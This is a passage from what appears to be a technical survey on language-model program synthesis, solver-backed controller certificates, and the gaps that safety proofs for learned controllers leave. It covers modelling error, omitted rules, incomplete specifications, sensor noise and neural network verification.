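| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

GPT-5 did about as well as the solvers on three of the four problems but far worse on reactive synthesis. Only 40 of its 204 failures there were candidates found to violate the specification. It reached its output limit 72 times, another 51 candidates had syntax errors, and the checker ran out of time on 41. The solvers were also usually much faster. On syntax-guided synthesis, successful runs averaged 1.8 seconds for the solver and 29 seconds for GPT-5.

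The experiments on protocol problems also tested whether a grammar helps. GPT-5 always followed the grammar, but about 30% of Qwen's answers broke it. Without the grammar, GPT-5 solved 149 problems instead of 136, and Qwen solved 133 instead of 102. A solver relies on the grammar to keep its search small, but for these language models it was an extra restriction.

Newer models given feedback overturned the result for reactive synthesis within two months. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings on all 1,586 problems from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. The winning solver had solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of counterexamples. Gemini solved 1,193 at first and 1,355 after feedback. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the counterexamples from that of the extra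 attempts.

Reasoning made a large difference, as GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems with it turned off. The newer study asked for circuits in Verilog, a standard hardware language that is more compact than the formats Egolf and colleagues used, so the two studies differ in more than their models.

*Natural Synthesis* also recovers some of a solver's ability to prove that a specification is impossible. The language model can write a strategy for the environment that defeats every possible circuit, and a checker then verifies the strategy. More than half of GPT-5.5's first-attempt successes, 752 of 1,392, were proofs of this kind. The method works because impossibility has a compact proof in reactive synthesis. If the model finds neither a circuit nor a winning strategy for the environment, it remains unknown whether the specification can be met.

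In the same study, the models also had to produce circuits that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. They succeeded on about 35 to 38 of 57 specifications, where success meant that the circuit passed at every size tested, as with the bounded checks in Sketch.

### Counterexamples that describe many failures at once

A counterexample gives a solver an exact constraint, but a language model has to infer what it implies. Liu and colleagues studied how to make counterexamples more useful to language models. In their task, the model tries to find a hidden regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, (ab)* describes any number of repetitions of "ab". A checker compares the model's expression with the hidden one and returns strings on which they disagree.

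If the counterexamples are individual strings such as S2#run and S8#run, the language model might wrongly add a special rule for the digits 2 and 8. Liu and colleagues instead group characters that have the same effect at a given point. They return S[0-9]#run, which stands for all ten strings with a digit in that position and so shows that the choice of digit does not matter.

The main experiments used GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The difficulty of an expression depends on how deeply its repetitions are nested. Clustered counterexamples raised the success rate from 48% to 86% at depth two and from 52% to 76% at depth three. On a second set of expressions with a richer notation, they raised the rate at depth two from 61% to 78%. Each figure comes from about 20 expressions, each run once, so small differences would mean little, but clustering never lowered the success rate.

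The full system also tests every candidate on all known counterexamples and asks the language model to repair any that fail. Removing this step lowered the success rate at depth three from 76% to 67%. A simpler version of the system did no better when it requested ten candidates per round instead of one.

Stronger models gained less from feedback because they left fewer failures for it to correct. At depth three, GPT-oss-120B went from 19% with random examples to 76% with the full system, while GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting went from 75% to 86%. The reactive synthesis results show the same pattern. Feedback helped Gemini solve 162 more problems and GPT-5.5 solve 75 more.

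### Certificates that come from a solver

A language model can also only set up the problem and let a solver find the controller. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called S2C that starts from a request such as "settling time under 3s with strong disturbance rejection". GPT-5 turns the request into numbers, including a target settling time and a limit γ on how much disturbances may affect the system. A solver then finds the controller.

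The environment model is linear:

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + Ew

where x is the state, u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance such as wind. The controller is u = Kx, so the unknown is the table of numbers K. The H-infinity norm measures the worst-case effect of a disturbance, by comparing the total energy of the system's response with that of the disturbance.

For example, in continuous time with wind w added, the state s of the one-dimensional system from earlier sections changes at the rate s + a + w. The controller a = −3s makes this rate −2s + w. A steady wind of 1 then holds the state at 0.5, and no other disturbance has a larger relative effect, so the norm is 0.5. Without wind, the state shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) and falls to 2% of its starting value in 1.95 seconds.

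For larger systems, the bounded-real lemma gives a matrix inequality that, if satisfied, guarantees a norm below γ. The inequality contains a second unknown matrix, P, which also defines a Lyapunov function. As with barrier certificates, searching for the controller K and its proof together creates a product of unknowns, KP. For linear systems, treating this product as a single unknown, Y = KP, makes the inequality linear in P and Y. The search is then convex, and K = YP⁻¹ recovers the controller.

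The guarantee therefore comes from the theorem and the numerical solver, not the language model. If the language model outputs an infeasible γ, the solver finds no solution. If its output doesn't match the request, the solver may correctly certify a controller that the user did not want. The system can also relax the target when the solver fails, so the final certificate may be for a weaker requirement than the original. The certificate covers only the linear model, which came from a benchmark library rather than from the language model.

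Li and colleagues report that S2C found a stabilizing controller for all 14 test systems, compared with 50% to 71% for standard methods used once. These percentages are hard to interpret because 12 of the 14 systems were already stable, so a controller that did nothing would have succeeded on those 12 (86%) by the paper's definition. The systems were also small, with two to four state variables. Replacing GPT-5 with weaker models lowered the success rate but does not weaken the certificates of the controllers that the solver did find.

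*LLM2Cert* (2026) gives the language model more of the work: the model proposes the certificate itself, and an SMT solver or Lean checks it.

Misread requests need a different remedy, because the solver cannot detect them. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for data-access rules by breaking the written requirements into small formal statements, each of which a person or another language model approves before synthesis begins. A language model then writes the rules, and an SMT-based checker returns counterexamples, such as a request that the rules wrongly allow. The worked example, run with Claude Haiku 5.5, is a music-sharing app in which band members may download tracks. If the formal statement requires only that a user have the role "band member", members of any band could download the album. The checker would accept rules based on that statement, so the reviewer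 has to catch the mistake. On 200 tasks with independently written correct answers, the system's rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the rules directly.

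## What a proof about a synthesized controller leaves out

A proof that a pendulum controller is safe applies to equations that model the pendulum. Whether a real pendulum stays up also depends on how accurate those equations are, whether the specification covers everything that matters, and whether the controller receives the pendulum's true state.

### The error in one time step

One modelling error comes from Euler's method, which Zhu and colleagues use to turn a rate of change into a next state. Suppose s changes at a rate equal to s, and the time step is 0.1. Starting from s = 1, Euler's method keeps the rate at 1 for the whole step and gives 1.1. The rate actually rises with s, so the exact answer is e^0.1, or about 1.1052. The error is close to half the square of the time step, so shrinking the step to 0.01 reduces the error from about 0.005 to about 0.00005.

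An error this small can still make an unsafe controller look safe. Add a push a that the controller holds constant during the step, so that s changes at the rate s + a. Euler's method then gives the one-dimensional system from earlier sections, with next state 1.1s + 0.1a. The exact next state is

e^0.1 × s + (e^0.1 − 1) × a ≈ 1.1052s + 0.1052a

With the controller a = −ks, the Euler version is safe for every k from 1 to 21, but the exact version is safe only up to about 20.02. At k = 20.5, the Euler version multiplies s by −0.95 at each step, so the barrier certificate s² − 1 meets all its conditions. The exact version multiplies s by −1.051 instead, so the system swings a little further from side to side at each step. Starting from s = 0.5, it reaches an unsafe state after 28 steps.

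The controller with k = 3 has no such problem, because the exact multiplier is 0.790 instead of 0.8. Zhu and colleagues mention that more precise methods, such as Runge–Kutta, can replace Euler's. For a nonlinear system, these methods produce longer polynomials, which make a certificate harder to find.

### Disturbances with a known limit

Another remedy is to include the error in the model. Zhu and colleagues allow the rate of change to be f(s, a) + d, where d is an unknown disturbance that stays within fixed limits. With k = 3, the invariant from −1 to 1 still holds if each step is shifted by up to 0.2, because 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Euler's error is at most about 0.01, so most of that margin is left for wind or a small error in the assumed mass.

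The certificate's step condition also has to change. The printed condition requires that E never rise, which is too strict because a gust that moves the state away from the lowest point of E will generally raise E. The weaker condition mentioned earlier, which only keeps the system inside the invariant, would be enough, but it generally makes the search non-convex.

Someone also has to supply the limits on d. Zhu and colleagues assume these can be found by fitting a normal distribution to measurements, but a normal distribution is unbounded. If the limits were set at three standard deviations, d would fall outside them at about 0.27% of steps, or on average 13 or 14 times in one of their 5,000-step runs. A single breach may do no harm, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

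### Equations learned from data

Sometimes nobody knows the equations. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, learn them while the controller is training. Their 2024 system, VELM, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current controller and record each state, action and next state.
2. Search for a formula f that predicts the next state, using only arithmetic, sines and cosines.
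3. Find the largest error ε that f makes on the record. The model then allows any next state within ε of the prediction.
4. Train a neural network in this model by reinforcement learning.
5. Fit a linear controller, with separate coefficients for each time step, that imitates the network and is provably safe in the model. Use it to shield the network on the next run.

VELM learns formulas because errors build up quickly when a verifier follows a neural model over many steps. For cart-pole, it found that the next position is the old position plus 0.02 times the velocity, which is Euler's rule with a time step of 0.02. Another equation included the term 0.3 × cos(angle − 1.58), which is almost 0.3 × sin(angle). The two would be equal if the shift were π/2, or about 1.571.

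The guarantee is probabilistic. If, for every state and action, the true next state falls outside the model's range with probability less than δ, the system is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. For δ = 0.1% and 200 steps, this bound is only about 82%. Raising it to 99% over the same 200 steps requires a δ of about 1 in 20,000.

For a fixed formula, the chance that a new error exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is about 1/(n + 1), so establishing this δ would take around 20,000 recorded steps. Even then, the figure would apply only to situations like the recorded ones, but the theorem requires it to hold everywhere.

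Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks with up to seven state variables. The first controller has no shield because there is no model yet. After that, violations were close to zero, and VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that predicts only a few steps ahead with a neural model. On cart-pole, VELM's shield overrode 12% of actions, compared with 81% for SPICE's. VELM did worst on a molecular network that starts close to its unsafe region. The shield overrode 49% of actions there, and the reward fell below that of an unshielded learner.

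VELM learns a new model whenever an observed state falls outside the predicted range. This corrects errors that show up in the data, but only after the system has reached the unpredicted state.

### A wall that the model omits

A model can also match all its data and still lack an important rule. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, from August 2026, studies this problem in environment models that a language model writes as programs. A program passes the test if it reproduces a sample of random runs, and a planner then uses it to choose actions. In one example, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or head for a larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way there.

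If a single random run hits the wall with probability r, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, as in tests of a policy that rarely fails. With the wall at position 2, r is 0.317, so a sample of 40 runs almost certainly includes a collision. With the wall at position 10, r is 0.0024, and 40 runs all miss it 91% of the time. Testing the finished program on 40 fresh runs lowers the chance that every run misses the wall only to 83%, because the two samples total just 80 runs. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 1,250 runs in total.

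A program that omits the wall is exactly correct everywhere else. The planner that used such a program drove right and ended up pinned against the wall in every episode, while a planner with the true model went left. A safety proof about the same program would also fail to account for the wall.

Smooth errors are easier to find. Suppose neither the model's prediction nor the true next state can change by more than L times the change in its inputs. If the two differ by η at one point, they must differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of that point, which is 0.45 when η = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 1. A wall stops the cart abruptly, so no such L exists and the error can occupy a very small region.

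When the sample did include a collision, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, they wrote no correct rule in 156 attempts, most often giving a threshold on a single coordinate instead. A three-line least-squares fit that assumed a circle could recover the region from many of the same samples, so the failures were not all due to the data.

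Collecting more random runs is inefficient because random actions rarely reach the states a planner steers toward. In the cart example, only about 2% of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region that the acceptance test reliably checked. Testing on the controller's own runs, as DAgger does for imitation, would find the wall at once, but on a real machine that would mean a collision. Without such testing, knowledge of the wall has to come from outside the data. The paper proves that if no sampled run touches the wall, no score based on predictions for the sampled steps can distinguish a program with the wall from one without it.

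### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A correct model is not enough if the specification is incomplete. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must always return periodically to its charging station. A robot that never leaves the station satisfies this requirement. The paper proposes combining the formal requirement with an ordinary reward, such as points for collecting objects. A shielded network already combines the two, since the network learns from the reward and the shield enforces the specification.

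The pendulum's specification is also incomplete because it omits the motor's strength. At the corner of the starting set where the angle is 20° and the angular velocity is 20° per second, the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, with both quantities in radians, outputs a push of about −6.3. A motor that can supply only 1 would not behave as the proof assumes. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues required the push to stay between −1 and 1. Directly training a linear program to meet this limit failed, but they found one by imitating a neural network.

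That fix depends on someone noticing the gap. Specification mining is meant to infer requirements from recorded behaviour, but Manganaris and colleagues report that current methods extract only narrow kinds, because the space of possible requirements is enormous. Recordings also have a limited length, so if a pendulum stays up in every ten-minute recording, the data fit both "stay up forever" and "stay up for ten minutes".

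### Sensors in place of the state

The barrier certificates in earlier sections assume that the controller reads the state exactly. If the sensor instead reports s + e, the controller a = −3s applies −3(s + e), and the next state is 0.8s − 0.3e. The interval from −1 to 1 is still an invariant as long as e is between −2/3 and 2/3. The shield, however, has to check every state that fits the reading, because if the error can be 0.1, a reading of 0.95 could mean a true state of 1.05.

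Such a limit is hard to find for a camera, because the error depends on the light, the weather and the scene. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early proof that includes a simpler sensor, LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. In that proof, Sun and colleagues (2019) verified a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and senses its surroundings with LiDAR. The proof required linear equations of motion and dividing the environment into finitely many pieces, whose number can grow explosively.

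Other methods look for perception failures without proving that none exist. Dreossi and colleagues (2019) search for perception errors that would make a self-driving car violate its specification, then check whether the car's neural network makes them. Run-time monitors can stop a robot when its sensor readings look unlike those in its training data.

Verifying a recurrent network also requires knowing which memory contents can arise from real histories, as Marzari and colleagues point out. Standard methods include impossible memory contents, which lead to false alarms. The finite-state controllers described earlier avoid this because a model checker can list every reachable combination of state and memory, though only for a finite model with known observations.

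### Checking the network itself

A neural network might not need a program to guard it if verifiers could check the network directly. Marzari and colleagues divide such checks into two kinds. A one-step check determines whether any input in a given set makes the network choose a forbidden action. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the set contains all the LiDAR readings that bounded noise could produce there. The check passes if the network never chooses "forward" for any of these readings. It does not use the environment model.

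A many-step check tests whether any run from the starting set ever reaches an unsafe state. A network can pass a one-step check for each situation and still fail the many-step check, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a state with no safe way out.

Even the one-step check is NP-hard for networks whose units output max(0, z), which are common. If x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "x and y", while 1 − x computes "not x". These two operations can build any true-or-false formula, and a few extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input makes such a network output 1 therefore means solving the SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

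Fast verifiers compute bounds instead of exact answers and refine them only where necessary. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading tool does this. Suppose the property is

max(0, x) − x/2 + 0.1 > 0, for all x from −1 to 1

The verifier might replace max(0, x) with the simple lower bound 0. This leaves −x/2 + 0.1, which can be as low as −0.4, so the result is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the range at 0, so that max(0, x) is exactly 0 on the left half and exactly x on the right. The expression is at least 0.1 on both halves, which completes the proof. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

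In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues collected, bounding methods scaled better than exact solvers. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, while an approximate method found 91% of them in 12.8 seconds. The benchmarks are all one-step checks on simple networks, and no standard ones exist for many-step checks.

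Many-step checks are harder because bounds widen over time. For the earlier controller a = −3s, with s between −0.5 and 0.5, a verifier that bounds the action separately from the state places a between −1.5 and 1.5. It then bounds the next state, 1.1s + 0.1a, by ±0.7, although the true range is ±0.4. The bound grows by 40% per step and passes the unsafe limit of 2 after five steps, even though the real state shrinks towards zero. Tools that track how the action depends on the state reduce this growth but don't eliminate it for nonlinear systems.

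Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train networks so that such proofs succeed, gradually lengthening the period the proof must cover. Like the loop of Zhu and colleagues, their method can use different controllers for different starting states. On five control problems, Wu and colleagues proved safety for up to about ten times as many steps as earlier methods did, but still for a limited time.

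### Unlimited time for a neural controller

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found network verifiers ineffective for unlimited time and complex dynamics. This is no longer true in general, because a verifier does not have to follow the system forward if someone supplies an invariant. In the one-dimensional Euler system, the next state stays between −1 and 1 exactly when

−10 − 11s ≤ a ≤ 10 − 11s

If a verifier proves that the network's action satisfies this condition for every s from −1 to 1, the network is safe forever in the model. The verifier performs the shield's check in advance for every state in the invariant.

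*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this idea to continuous time. It starts from a control envelope, which is a rule for which actions are allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe. For cruise control behind a car moving at constant speed, the envelope always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only under conditions that guarantee the cars will not collide. The controller must choose a new action at least every T seconds. The proof also covers the motion between these choices, so it does not rely on Euler's method.

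Their method turns the envelope into a one-step property of the network and checks it throughout the invariant. Such properties often contain products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle. The tool therefore replaces them with linear approximations and uses exact reasoning where a counterexample might exist. Teuber and colleagues also applied the tool to steering and to an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, where they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped the failures in others. The method requires an envelope that has already been proved, and for some systems the control literature contains a suitable one.

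A neural network can also supply the certificate. In an example by Li, Zhong and colleagues, a second network computes a Lyapunov function V, and the verifier checks that

V(next state) < 0.9 × V(state) + 0.000001

throughout a box of states. The small constant is there because V cannot decrease at the target itself. Choose a number c of at least 0.00001 such that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the box. From any of these states, V at the next step is below 0.9c + 0.000001, which is no more than c. The set is therefore an invariant, so the proof covers unlimited time.

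The 2019 finding still applies to tools that only follow the system forward in time. Teuber and colleagues report that approximation errors prevented the closed-loop verifiers they compared from providing unlimited-time guarantees.

### System sizes and real machines

These results come from quite different kinds of system:

| Approach | Systems | Time covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial certificate and shield (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 to 18 variables | unlimited |
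| Shield on learned formulas (Wang and Zhu) | up to 7 variables | length of the task |
| Network checked against an envelope (Teuber and colleagues) | cruise control, aircraft avoidance, steering | unlimited |
| Network trained to be verifiable (Wu and colleagues) | five control problems | limited number of steps |

The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Xiong and Jagannathan's 896-variable system was far larger than any of these, but it was linear.

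Zhu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, as did Wang and Zhu, whose "real environment" is a simulator that the learned model is trained to match. Manganaris and colleagues find that for methods that follow sets of states through a neural controller, most successful demonstrations also used small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

The methods in their survey that have reached real robots generally give weaker guarantees. Run-time monitors have detected failures in real one-armed and two-armed robots handling objects. Bansal and colleagues (2020) steered a real system safely around people using probabilistic predictions of where they might go. A monitor can often stop a robot arm when something looks wrong, but a drone in flight still needs a safe action to take next.
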